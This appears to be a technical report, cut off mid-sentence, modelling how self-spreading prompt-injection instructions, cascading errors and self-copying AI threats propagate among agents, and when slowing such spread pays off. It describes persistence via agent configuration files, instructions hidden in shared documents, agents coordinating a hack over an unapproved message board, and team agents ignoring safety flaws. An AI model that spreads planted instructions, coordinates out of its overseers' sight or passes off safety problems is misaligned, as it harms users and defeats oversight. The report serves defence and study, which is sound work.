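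An agent recovered when newer pictures pushed the image out of its album. β is the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. An agent asks the question in only half of its chats, so it infects an average of β/2 agents a round if its partners are all uninfected. It stays infected for an average of 1/γ rounds. R is therefore β/(2γ), and the infection dies out if β is no more than twice γ. Gu and colleagues proposed this condition as a test for any defence, but left open how to build a practical defence that would pass.

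Above the threshold, the infected share of the population levels off at 1 − 1/R, as it did for the computer viruses in the IBM simulation. The same level can be written in terms of rates. Let b be the rate at which one infected agent infects others while they are all clean, and d its recovery rate. If a share i of all agents is infected, new infections come to b × i × (1 − i) and recoveries to d × i. The two are equal when the infected share is

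1 − d/b.

When reinfection is possible, a measure that slows the spread can lower the share of agents infected in the long run as well as delay infections. Cutting R from 5 to 1.25 lowers the steady infected share from 80% to 20%, where it remains as long as the measure is in place.

### How much cleaning would reverse AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading instruction on unmodified OpenClaw agents in a closed network. The 2,250 trials covered five models and three routes of infection: a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace and a direct message. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the instruction in its configuration file, carried out the harmful action after a restart and then passed the instruction on during an ordinary conversation. The success rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

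These rates allow up to three attempts per target. The first attempt alone succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 in 22% of trials. In a separate test of 90 trials, no agent removed the instruction from the configuration file by itself, even after five restarts.

Zhang and colleagues then projected the spread through 40,000 agents. Each agent has contact with k = 5 others per cycle, which is one round of contacts, and owners clean some share of the infected agents in each cycle. A cleaned agent can catch the instruction again. If a is the success rate and c is the share cleaned per cycle, the infection and recovery rates are

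b = ln(1 + k × a) and d = −ln(1 − c).

The logarithms turn per-cycle figures into continuous rates. For Kimi-K2.5 with half the infected agents cleaned per cycle, b is ln 3, or 1.10, and d is ln 2, or 0.69. The steady infected share is 1 − 0.69/1.10, or 37%.

| Model | Success rate | Infected share with 5% cleaned per cycle | Infected share with 50% cleaned per cycle | Cleaning per cycle needed to reverse the spread |
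|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 95% | 37% | 67% |
| GLM-5 | 56% | 96% | 48% | 74% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 96% | 48% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 97% | 56% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84% | 97% | 58% | 81% |

The last column follows from Zhang and colleagues' formula, though they do not calculate it. The spread reverses once d exceeds b, which happens when c is greater than k × a/(1 + k × a). With Kimi-K2.5, one infected agent becomes three in a cycle, so defenders have to clean more than two of every three infected agents. The paper's conclusion that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent an infection across the whole network holds for the two cleaning rates it tested, but by the same formula the infection dies out once the rate passes a threshold between 67% and 81%, depending on the model.

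Such rates would be hard to reach, because defenders would have to clean the average infected agent within 0.9 of a cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.6 of a cycle for MiniMax-M2.5. People could hardly keep up if agents meet five others in an hour, but they might if agents take a week to meet that many. The formula also assumes that defenders find new infections as easily as old ones. If they can find only agents infected in an earlier cycle, each of those agents has already infected two to four others, so even cleaning all the agents they find would not reverse the early growth.

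### Two reproduction numbers in one paper

Zhang and colleagues use two reproduction numbers. The first, k × a, is the number of agents that one infected agent infects in a single cycle when the rest are clean. It ignores removal and ranges from 2.0 to 4.2. The second, b/d, also accounts for how long an agent stays infected, and it corresponds to the R used for copies and computer viruses. It ranges from 21 to 32 with 5% cleaning and from 1.6 to 2.4 with 50% cleaning.

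Only b/d shows whether the infection will grow. If each agent met one other per cycle and the success rate was 63%, the average for the five models, k × a would be 0.63, which looks safe. But with 5% cleaning, b/d would be 9.5 and about 90% of the agents would end up infected. With 50% cleaning, b/d would be 0.7 and the infection would die out, as the paper's projection shows. k × a can also suggest growth when the infection is shrinking. In a network of Kimi-K2.5 agents with 70% cleaning, for example, it is still 2.0 although the infection is dying out.

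Because the values of b/d are high, a defence can do well in a test but achieve little across a network. Zhang and colleagues added written warnings to the agents' instructions, taken from advice that OpenClaw users share. The most detailed set cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. In their formula, with 5% cleaning, that lowers the steady infected share from 96% to 95%. The warnings would still slow early growth.

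Another defence, which restricted the commands an agent could run, blocked all the harmful actions but did not stop the instruction from spreading. Agents still saved it in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% with no defence. An owner who saw no damage would have little reason to look for the infection, and anyone who later relaxed the restriction would bring the harm back.

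With OpenClaw's sandbox switched on, no trial ended in an infection. The sandbox is an isolated environment whose contents, including any changes to the configuration file, disappear when a session ends. But the sandbox was switched off in all 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read.

The projection probably overstates how fast the instructions would spread. Zhang and colleagues point out that real channels carry a lot of other traffic, that people may notice a strange request, and that not every agent runs with default settings. The projection also assumes that every agent has five contacts, which is not true of real networks.

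### A few agents do most of the spreading

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked which personal assistants infected which others. The assistants had private memories and could not message each other, but their users asked them to read and write documents, which the users then shared. An instruction hidden in one document enters an assistant's memory, and the assistant later writes it into another document. Infected assistants also sent their documents to a server run by the attacker, which restored the instruction's full wording, so the measured infection rates are higher than they would have been without the server.

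The largest experiment ran each of four models in three simulated networks of 30 assistants, for 12 runs in total. Every run started with three poisoned documents. Of the 360 assistants, 318 became infected. Of these, 53% infected nobody, while the fifth that spread the infection most caused 69% of the transmissions. Epidemiologists call this superspreading. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run.

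Among assistants that had at least five turns, the well-connected ones caught the instruction about as often as the others (93% versus 92%), but more assistants read their documents afterwards. In one run, a single document led directly or indirectly to 22 of 30 infections, and it was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it.

Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. Those infected in the next 15 steps averaged between 0.4 and 0.9. No defence was in place, and this average, R, fell below 1 because uninfected assistants were running out. The number of infected assistants kept rising because none of them lost the instruction, and an R below 1 reduces the number of cases only if something removes existing ones.

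These values are rough estimates based on 19 to 30 early infections per model. The highest, for Kimi-K2.6, includes the assistant that infected 19 others. Without it, that model's early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.1. Because the researchers designed the networks so that outbreaks would neither die out nor spread to everyone too easily, the values are weak evidence about R in a real office.

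Superspreading suggests concentrating defences on a few agents. The early R, averaged over the four models, was 1.66. Blocking everything from the most prolific fifth of agents would cut it to about 0.5, if that fifth had the same share of the early transmissions, while blocking a random fifth would leave it at 1.3. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore recommends screening the documents of the most widely read assistants first.

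The real gain would be smaller, because the researchers identified the top fifth after the event. Even if every assistant had been equally likely to spread the instruction, the top fifth would have caused a little over half of the transmissions by chance. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models, the top fifth caused 49% and no assistant infected more than three others, so singling out a few would have helped little. But a defender can find out in advance which agents have the most readers, and selecting those agents would have identified the three largest spreaders.

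Uneven spreading also makes an instruction introduced through a single agent more likely to die out. With an R of 1.66 and the unevenness measured across the four models, a standard branching calculation gives a 64% chance that the chain of infections from one agent ends by itself. That chance would be 33% if every agent were equally likely to spread the instruction. A company could therefore see several small outbreaks die out and wrongly conclude that R was below 1 in its network.

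A measure aimed at a few agents must also cover the documents they have written. Resetting an assistant's memory removes one infection, but the assistant can catch the instruction again from a shared file. In one run, the first assistant to read a poisoned document resisted it. Three others later read it, and they and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of the run's 28 cases.

### Estimating R for a real deployment

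Wu and colleagues left R to be estimated for each deployment because testing a single exchange gives only one of the quantities needed to calculate it. In each of their 20 test scenarios, an agent took over a task from another agent that had planned a harmful action and was about to carry it out. Four models did harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks after inheriting such a plan. An agent may therefore often continue a harmful plan even if it almost never starts one.

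If every agent that acted on the plan also passed it on, R would exceed 1 once an infected agent handed its work to more than 2.5 others at the 40% rate, or to just over one at the 95% rate. But the test stopped after one handover, so it could not show how often agents pass a plan on. It did not measure recovery either, and agents that did no harm had sometimes only run out of time or left the task unfinished. To estimate R, an operator would have to record which sessions read text from which others, how many adopted it, how many passed it on and how long each stayed affected.

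Even counting contacts can be difficult. Wu and colleagues examined publicly available set-ups for testing agents and found one in which two supposedly separate runs could exchange data over a default network connection. Agents can also create unplanned contacts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, according to METR (2026). Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. This shows large-scale contact but not necessarily contagion, since, as Wu and colleagues note, agents with similar tasks might have found the board independently.

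*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how instructions spread along chains of agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Agents that saved the instruction in the file that loads at the start of every session infected 55% of the agents they met, so it would keep spreading if each met at least two others. Agents that saved it in another file infected 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it again, so each would have to meet at least six for it to keep spreading.

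The text also changed as it spread. After passing through several agents, one instruction promoting American dominance had become a note about depending on Linux computers. In some chains, the altered text spread as effectively as the original. A defender who searched only for the original wording would miss these cases, although the altered text may no longer be harmful.

Several results in *Mind Viruses* suggest a low R in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the instructions on, though GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves made agents almost completely immune. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the instructions, which also raises the recovery rate. The warnings in the AgentWorm study were much less effective, perhaps because they did not describe self-spreading text and the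 models were different.

On an imitation social network, Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get instructions to spread through posts alone, because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and other posts diluted the text. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, they found several attempts to spread instructions, but none was very successful. They judge the risk to be real but currently limited.

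That judgement depends partly on how hard an attacker is willing to search. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that finding a text that spread among GPT-OSS-120B assistants took 109 trial runs. Finding one for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 runs, and almost nothing worked for much of that search, but the model calls cost only about $200. A model that resists every known text may still be susceptible to one that nobody has found. But Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched for texts that would get past their short warning, and the warning still worked.

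## Failures that trigger further failures

A cascading failure is a series of failures in which each one makes others more likely. When a power line shuts down, for example, its electricity moves onto other lines and may overload them. Unlike contagion, such as an instruction that each AI agent passes on to others, a cascade can happen without anything being copied. If one agent draws up a flawed plan, the agents that carry it out may make quite different mistakes as a result.

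The counterpart of R is the branching ratio, λ, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If λ is below 1, the expected total from one failure is 1/(1 − λ), the same formula as for R. A ratio of 0.5 gives a total of 2 failures, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. A defence that prevents just 9% of further failures lowers the ratio from 0.99 to 0.9, which cuts the expected total tenfold even though the ratio was already below 1. By comparison, blocking 9% of copying in the earlier example of AI copies, where R was 5, would delay the millionth copy by three days.

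Small cuts are worth more against cascades because, in a usable system, each failure normally causes fewer than one further failure on average. Bad weather, worn parts and ordinary mistakes keep starting new failures, so nobody expects to eliminate them, and the important thing is how many more each one causes.

The average also does not show the rare cascades that do the most harm. *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) gives a formula for the chance that a single failure brings down a whole system, in this case one with 1,000 components.

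| Branching ratio | Expected total in a very large system | Chance that one failure brings down all 1,000 components |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 in 40 |
| 1.2 | no limit | 1 in 3 |

If each failure triggers more than one further failure on average, a cascade may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until it exhausts the system. Most of the rise in the risk of total collapse, from negligible to serious, comes just below this threshold rather than in a jump at it. In a system of 1,000 components, a ratio of 0.99 further failures per failure leads to about 41 failures on average, instead of the 100 expected with unlimited components, because the largest cascades run out of components. Lowering the ratio to 0.9 cuts average damage about fourfold, but it makes total collapse over a thousand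 times less likely.

### Counting failures on a power grid

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, estimated branching ratios from 8,864 line outages that a North American utility logged over ten years. They assigned outages more than an hour apart to different cascades, and within a cascade they started a new stage after any gap of more than a minute. The resulting 5,227 cascades had 6,254 outages in their first stages and 1,143 in their second, so each first-stage outage led to an average of 0.18 second-stage outages.

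The ratio of outages in each stage to those in the stage before rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 over the next three stages, then levelled off at about 0.75. It rose because each outage weakens the grid, so the next one does more damage. The average over all stages was 0.29, because most cascades ended immediately. One outage would lead to a total of about 1.4 outages at a constant ratio of 0.29, but 4 at 0.75, so an operator who knew only the average would underestimate the long cascades.

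Dobson and Carreras concluded that reducing the ratio early in a cascade does the most to prevent large cascades. Lowering the first ratio from 0.18 to 0.09 halves the number of failures that follow, while taking the same amount off the ratio of 0.68 three stages later cuts the failures after that point by 13%.

These ratios may be somewhat too high. Dobson and Carreras used only the timing of the outages, so a storm that knocked out three lines within an hour would count as one cascade even if no outage had caused another.

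### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

The branching ratio of a power grid depends on how heavily it is loaded. A heavily loaded line has little room for extra power, and when it fails, it shifts more power onto the other lines. In several models that Dobson and colleagues describe, the risk of a large blackout rises sharply once the load passes a critical level. Grids have automatic equipment that reduces the load within seconds by deliberately disconnecting some customers, which is called load shedding.

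The effect of cutting electricity demand during a cascade depends on how much is cut and when, as a simplified grid shows. Suppose ten identical lines can carry 100 megawatts each and customers need 920 megawatts, so each line carries 92. If one line fails, the other nine have to carry about 102 each. Safety equipment disconnects an overloaded line, which leaves 115 for each of the remaining eight, and soon every line is out and nobody has power. Cutting demand by 20 megawatts right after the first failure brings the nine lines down to 100 each, which stops the cascade and still meets about 98% of the original demand.

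If the equipment sheds only 10 megawatts, the nine lines carry 101 each and a second line fails. The grid must then shed another 110 megawatts to survive on eight lines. Delay also raises the amount that must be shed, from 20 megawatts after one failure to 120 after two and 220 after three. If the equipment sheds too little at first and then sheds no more, the remaining customers lose power too.

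The cut-off is less abrupt on a real grid. Lines differ, and a slightly overloaded one may hold for a while, so shedding half the necessary load can still lower the chance of the next failure. Speed is still essential because several lines can fail within a minute, while human operators may take up to an hour to act.

In August 2003 a cascade in north-eastern America disconnected 61,800 megawatts in an area with 50 million people. Many other cascades have stopped well short of blacking out a whole grid. Dobson and colleagues suggest that load shedding may be one reason, and islanding, which splits a grid into sections that run separately, another. But shedding does not always end a cascade. Wierzbicki and Dobson note in *An approach to statistical estimation of cascading failure propagation in blackouts* that large blackouts shed load progressively as they grow. In their simulations, the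 amount shed multiplied from stage to stage at about the same rate as the line outages.

### Errors that pass along a team of AI agents

Errors can cascade through a team of AI agents because one agent's output is the next one's input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an agent will typically accept a dubious result that a human colleague might question. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Barrak's test of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

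In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in each of six widely used frameworks for agent teams. In five of the six, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the error, even in teams that included a reviewer. In two frameworks where a coordinator directs several workers, the infection rate was 100% when the error began with the coordinator, but only 10% and 16% when it began with a worker. The error also became harder to correct over time. In one test, a correction at the second step had to overcome one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth.

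Xie and colleagues followed a single false statement, so their experiment is partly about contagion. They also put the statement in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent has good reason to rely on, so an ordinary mistake might not spread as far.

Errors can also shrink as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments in which agents took turns improving an answer. They scored each answer for hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or unsupported. In chains of three agents, the average score fell by more than a third, from 0.422 to 0.272. Accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the agents had lost some correct material along with the false. Agents asked to revise an answer may well catch more errors than agents asked to build on it.

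Nobody appears to have estimated a branching ratio for AI agents by counting the failures that each failure caused, as Dobson and Carreras did for power lines. The nearest attempt is *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), which gave 1,317 questions to a group of six agents and reported a reproduction number for false claims. This number comes from a formula for how likely agents are to adopt each other's claims, based on the sender's confidence and how much the agents disagree. The table gives the results under attack, with and without a defence that checks claims and isolates unreliable agents.

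| Connections between agents | Reproduction number, undefended | Reproduction number, defended | Cascade size, undefended | Cascade size, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 0.61 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Every agent to every other | 1.13 | 0.81 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| A few heavily connected agents | 1.21 | 0.92 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

The defence brought the number below 1 in two of the networks, and it was already below 1 in the ring. Cascades shrank by 43% to 48% in all three, so crossing the threshold made no special difference in a group this small. Without an attack, false claims became slightly less common from the first round to the last.

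Real failures would be hard to count because most raise no alarm. In the tests reported in *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures in agent teams were silent, meaning the system finished normally and gave a plausible but unusable answer. An investigator would have to check every intermediate result to find out which error led to which.

### Problems that nobody takes on

A team can also fail because no agent acts on a problem that a single agent would have fixed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No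 program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and lower costs.

A more capable model doesn't reliably make a safer team. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

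Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to see whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Some agents that saw the problem ignored it, explained it away or said it was another agent's job. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender task, which was not statistically significant. Even the 84% is a correlation, because the researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them.

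Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points, slightly more than replacing the team with a single agent did.

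The experiment suggests how a team's branching ratio could rise, although it did not measure a chain of failures. Suppose each error would cause 1.2 others if nobody checked anything. Checks that catch 25% of those lower the ratio to 0.9, and the expected total is 10 errors. If the agents become a little less careful and catch only 17.5%, the ratio is 0.99 and the expected total is 100.

### Failures that happen together

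Several agents can fail at the same time without affecting one another. Agents that run on the same model with the same prompt tend to misread the same document in the same way, so calculations that treat their failures as independent can be badly wrong.

Suppose five agents answer a question by majority vote and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time, and all five are wrong together once in 100,000 questions. If half of each agent's errors instead come from a weakness they all share, each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference. But the majority is now wrong on 5% of questions, and on nearly all of those the vote is unanimous.

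Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured the effect of a shared cause by giving factual errors to teams of agents arranged in six ways and running on three Qwen models. When a single agent received the error, the teams' accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When the error was in material that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. In one arrangement it fell from 38% to 8%. Other agents can often make up for one agent's error, but not if they have all read the same false statement.

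Yu and colleagues varied the shared input but not the model, and Srinivasan and colleagues built each team from a single model, so neither experiment shows how much a mixture of models would help.

Errors also cluster over time within a single agent. Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, tracked how far agents' picture of their task departed from its true state. In simulated customer service for a shop, a model of independent errors with the same average rate underestimated both the clustering and the largest bursts, though the bursts were still limited in size. Similarly, Dobson and colleagues found that methods that assume independence greatly underestimate how often the largest blackouts occur.

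A shared cause increases the number of initial failures, while the branching ratio determines how many more each of them causes. With a ratio of 0.5, one failure leads to an expected total of 2, including the first, and ten simultaneous failures lead to 20. Isolating agents from one another would lower the ratio but would not prevent the original ten. Preventing those would take different models, separate sources of information, or a check that does not rely on the same model and prompt.

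## The argument that slowing alone is worthless

A slowing measure leaves R above 1, so the threat keeps growing. The argument that the measure therefore achieves nothing has four premises.

1. After the measure, each case still more than replaces itself.
2. Nothing else stops the growth, so the threat reaches the same final size.
3. The harm depends on the size the threat reaches, whenever it gets there.
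4. Nothing that could finish the job arrives during the delay.

The conclusion is that slowing the threat is worthless unless the threat is also eliminated. A stronger version is that slowing does harm, because it uses up resources or political will needed for elimination.

The argument as applied to AI is a reconstruction, because no author appears to have stated all four premises about a spreading AI threat, although several hold one or two of them. The closest statements of the full argument come from epidemiologists and economists who argued about COVID-19.

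When a measure only slows the spread, each case still more than replaces itself by definition, but the argument that slowing is worthless requires this to be true of all the measures in force together. If R is 5, blocking half of all copying lowers it to 2.5 and blocking 70% lowers it to 1.5, so either measure alone only slows the spread. If the two work independently, together they let through 15% of copying, and R falls to 0.75. A defender who rejected each measure as worthless would therefore miss the chance to reverse the spread.

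### Elimination and mitigation in the pandemic

*SARS-CoV-2 elimination, not mitigation, creates best outcomes for health* (Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues, 2021) compared the mostly rich member countries of the OECD over the first year of the pandemic. Countries that aimed for elimination acted as strongly as they could to stop the virus spreading at home as soon as possible. Countries that chose mitigation tightened their rules in steps, so that hospitals could cope. Deaths per million people were about 25 times lower in the five countries that aimed for elimination (Australia, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea) than in those that chose mitigation. Their lockdowns were also shorter and less strict on average, and their economic growth recovered sooner.

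The five countries differed from the rest in many other ways, and Oliu-Barton and colleagues say that their comparison does not prove that the strategy caused the results. It also does not show whether mitigation is worthless, because it compares mitigation with elimination rather than with doing nothing. A measure can be much worse than the best alternative and still save many lives. Ferguson and colleagues compared mitigation with doing nothing, and in their model the best mitigation package halved the deaths, saving a quarter of a million lives.

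The countries that pursued mitigation did not always leave R above 1 either. *COVID-19 in Germany and China* (2021) notes that their governments usually had to add lockdowns once infections threatened to overwhelm the health services. These countries' death tolls partly reflect late and repeated suppression.

Researchers also disagree about which countries tried to eliminate the virus. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied 193 countries and territories and counted only Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan as eliminators. Over 2020 and 2021, these five had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than earlier trends would predict, while the others had 166.5 more. They class Iceland, Japan and South Korea as having practised mitigation or suppression. If this classification is right, three of the five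 successful countries in the OECD comparison did not have an elimination policy. Four of the five eliminators in the 2025 study are islands, and islands in general had about a third of the excess deaths of other places.

Studies that favour elimination do not favour it under all conditions. *Association of Simulated COVID-19 Policy Responses for Social Restrictions and Lockdowns* (2021) simulated four policies for the Australian state of Victoria. When only health-system costs were counted, one of the two elimination policies was the most cost-effective in 99% of runs. That share fell to about three-quarters when losses to the wider economy were included. Martignoni, Arino and Hurford (2024) found in *Is SARS-CoV-2 elimination or mitigation best?* that the answer depends on the region and the disease. Boyd and colleagues quote them as preferring elimination in regions with little travel and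 few ports of entry, and finding mitigation more feasible in large, well-connected cities. By that test, elimination is much better suited to a company's closed network than to the open internet.

### How far the threat gets in the end

Slowing a threat reduces its final size whenever the threat would otherwise stop for lack of new hosts, so the premise that slowing leaves the final size unchanged is false in those cases. The amount of reduction depends on whether a host that has cleared the infection can catch it again.

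Take first the case of lasting immunity, and let z be the share of all hosts that ever catch the infection. Each of them makes R attempts on average to infect others, so the average host faces R × z attempts. If the attempts land at random, the chance of facing none at all is e^(−Rz). That chance has to equal the share of hosts that escape, so

1 − z = e^(−Rz).

With reinfection, the share of hosts affected at any one time settles at 1 − 1/R, the level the IBM simulation reached. There is no final total, because the same hosts keep catching the infection. For the case with immunity, the table also gives the largest share of hosts affected at once, which is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

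| R with the measure in force | Share ever affected, with immunity | Share affected at the peak, with immunity | Steady share affected, with reinfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 48% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 23% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 6% | 33% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.4% | 9% |

Halving R from 5 to 2.5 lowers the share of hosts ever affected only from 99% to 89%. Halving it again, to 1.25, lowers the share to 37%. Someone who tried only the first cut might reasonably but wrongly conclude that slowing makes little difference to the total.

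If infection leaves hosts immune, even a temporary measure can permanently reduce the total number infected. If defenders lower R from 5 to about 2 and hold it there until the outbreak ends, about a fifth of hosts will escape infection, compared with fewer than one in a hundred without the measure. After the measure is lifted, a new case would reach five hosts, but about four would be immune, so it would infect only about one more and no large second outbreak could follow. A stronger temporary measure would leave enough hosts uninfected for a second outbreak, as Ferguson and colleagues found with suppression.

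The case with immunity applies to AI copies only if, whenever defenders clean a machine, they also close the route the AI used to get in. Otherwise the machine can be infected again, and for as long as the spread continues, the relevant figure is the steady share of machines that are infected.

Neither calculation helps much if the threat becomes dangerous while it occupies only a tiny part of the network. Suppose a million copies could do serious damage and a billion machines are vulnerable. The copies would reach a million with 99.9% of the machines still uninfected, so a shortage of machines would hardly slow them, and the premise is true for practical purposes. If only ten million machines were vulnerable and they could be reinfected, an R of 1.5 would still take the population to about 3.3 million. An R of 1.1 would hold it at about 900,000, so it would never reach a million even though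 nobody had reversed its growth.

### Harm that depends on timing

Many harms accumulate for as long as a threat is present. A copy that steals data or sends out attacks does some damage every day it runs, so the total depends on copy-days (one copy running for one day). In the earlier example, 100 copies become a million in 23 days, or in 61 if defenders halve the copying rate. If the population then stays at a million for the rest of the year, the slowed outbreak adds up to about 310 million copy-days, compared with 344 million for the unslowed one. It therefore does 10% less damage, although both reach the same size.

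By the same arithmetic, slowing an outbreak can increase the damage. If the authorities wait until there are a million copies and then shut them all down at once, the slowed outbreak accumulates 6.7 million copy-days and the unslowed one 2.5 million, because the slowed one spends longer at every size on the way up. Defenders who slow a threat should therefore not decide when to act by its size alone.

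Harm also depends on how many cases are active at once. Lowering R from 5 to 2.5 reduces the total affected by a tenth but halves the peak. If a company has 10,000 machines and enough technicians to deal with 2,500 affected ones at a time, they could handle a peak of 2,300 but not one of 4,800. Governments tried to "flatten the curve" for the same reason, to keep the number of sick people below what hospitals could treat.

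Sharov and Liebhold (1998), in *Bioeconomics of Managing the Spread of Exotic Pest Species with Barrier Zones*, modelled the economics of controlling pests such as the gypsy moth, which strips the leaves from trees and had been spreading across the United States for more than a century. The best policy in their model depends on how much land the pest already occupies. Eradication is best while the area is small, slowing the spread is best at intermediate sizes, and doing nothing is best once little land is left to protect. Doing nothing also becomes more attractive if the pest does less damage per square kilometre or if the discount rate (the rate at which people count future losses for less than present ones) is higher. Stopping the front completely is not the best choice unless a natural barrier helps.

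Slowing a pest can be worth the money even if the pest will eventually occupy all the land. Suppose that each square kilometre it occupies costs $100 a year, and that a programme makes the front advance ten kilometres a year less than it otherwise would. For each kilometre of front, the programme spares ten square kilometres in the first year, twenty in the second, and so on. At a discount rate of 5%, the programme is worth up to $20,000 a year per kilometre of front, provided that full occupation is a long way off.

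The premise fits a harm that happens only once, when the threat reaches a particular size, and cannot be undone. If a million copies could together cause an irreversible disaster, delaying it from day 23 to day 61 would matter little unless someone could use the extra 38 days to prevent it.

### Whether a remedy arrives in time

Suppose defenders are working on a permanent remedy, such as a patch for the weakness that the copies exploit. It takes 60 days on average, and the chance of finishing it is the same on every day. The chance that it is ready within t days is then

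1 − e^(−t/60).

The chance of stopping the threat in time is 32% for 23 days and 64% for 61 days. The measure thus doubles the chance, even though it neither reverses the growth nor changes the final size. How much a measure raises the chance depends heavily on how long the remedy takes.

| Average time to a remedy | Ready within 23 days | Ready within 61 days | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
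| 6 days | 98% | nearly 100% | 2 |
| 60 days | 32% | 64% | 32 |
| 600 days | 4% | 10% | 6 |
| No remedy in prospect | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The measure most improves the chance of arriving in time, by 35 percentage points, for a remedy that takes 39 days on average. A remedy that takes a week will probably arrive in time without the measure, and one that takes years will probably be late even with it. If the defenders knew exactly how long a remedy would take, the gain would be either 100 percentage points or zero. A patch that needs 45 days would arrive in time only with the measure, while one that needs 20 or 90 days would gain nothing.

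A delay can be worthwhile if it allows time for a remedy, even one that does not remove every copy. The remedy may be a second measure that brings R below 1, or preparation that makes a given number of copies less harmful. If half of the companies at risk used the 38 days to make offline backups, a million copies might destroy far less data than they would have on day 23.

All these figures assume that the threat stays the same while the defenders work. If the threat improves, the added time loses value in two ways. First, the copies may get better at spreading, for example by leaving useful notes for their successors, as small models did in Anthropic's experiments. Suppose the copying rate rises by 1% a day. The population then reaches a million in 20 days with no measure and in 43 days with copying halved at the start, so the measure adds 23 days instead of 38. It raises the chance of a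 timely remedy from 29% to 51%.

The copies may also become harder to stop. Suppose that the daily chance of finishing a remedy starts at the same level as before but halves every 20 days, because the copies keep changing their methods. Having 61 days instead of 23 then raises the chance of success only from 23% to 35%, and even an endless delay would raise it only to 38%. In that case, the defenders should do as much of their work as possible in the first weeks. If the defenders improve faster than the threat does, the later days are more valuable.

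### When slowing takes effort away from the remedy

*COVID-19: losing battles or winning the war?* (2020) comes close to the stronger claim that slowing does harm. It argues that mitigation looks cheap because the rules are milder, but the virus keeps circulating and responding to it takes more and more resources. Oliu-Barton and colleagues add that businesses hold back investment if they don't know when the next lockdown will come or how long it will last.

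Whether this makes slowing harmful depends on how much work on a remedy it displaces. Suppose halving the copying rate takes half the staff who would otherwise write the patch, so the patch takes 120 days on average instead of 60. The chance of having it within 61 days is then 40%. That is well below the full team's 64% over the same period, but above the 32% chance the full team would have in 23 days.

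The break-even point follows from the growth rates. If a measure lowers the growth rate from r to r′, it lengthens the wait by a factor of r/r′. When progress on the remedy is proportional to the staff working on it, the measure improves the odds as long as it takes less than a share

1 − r′/r

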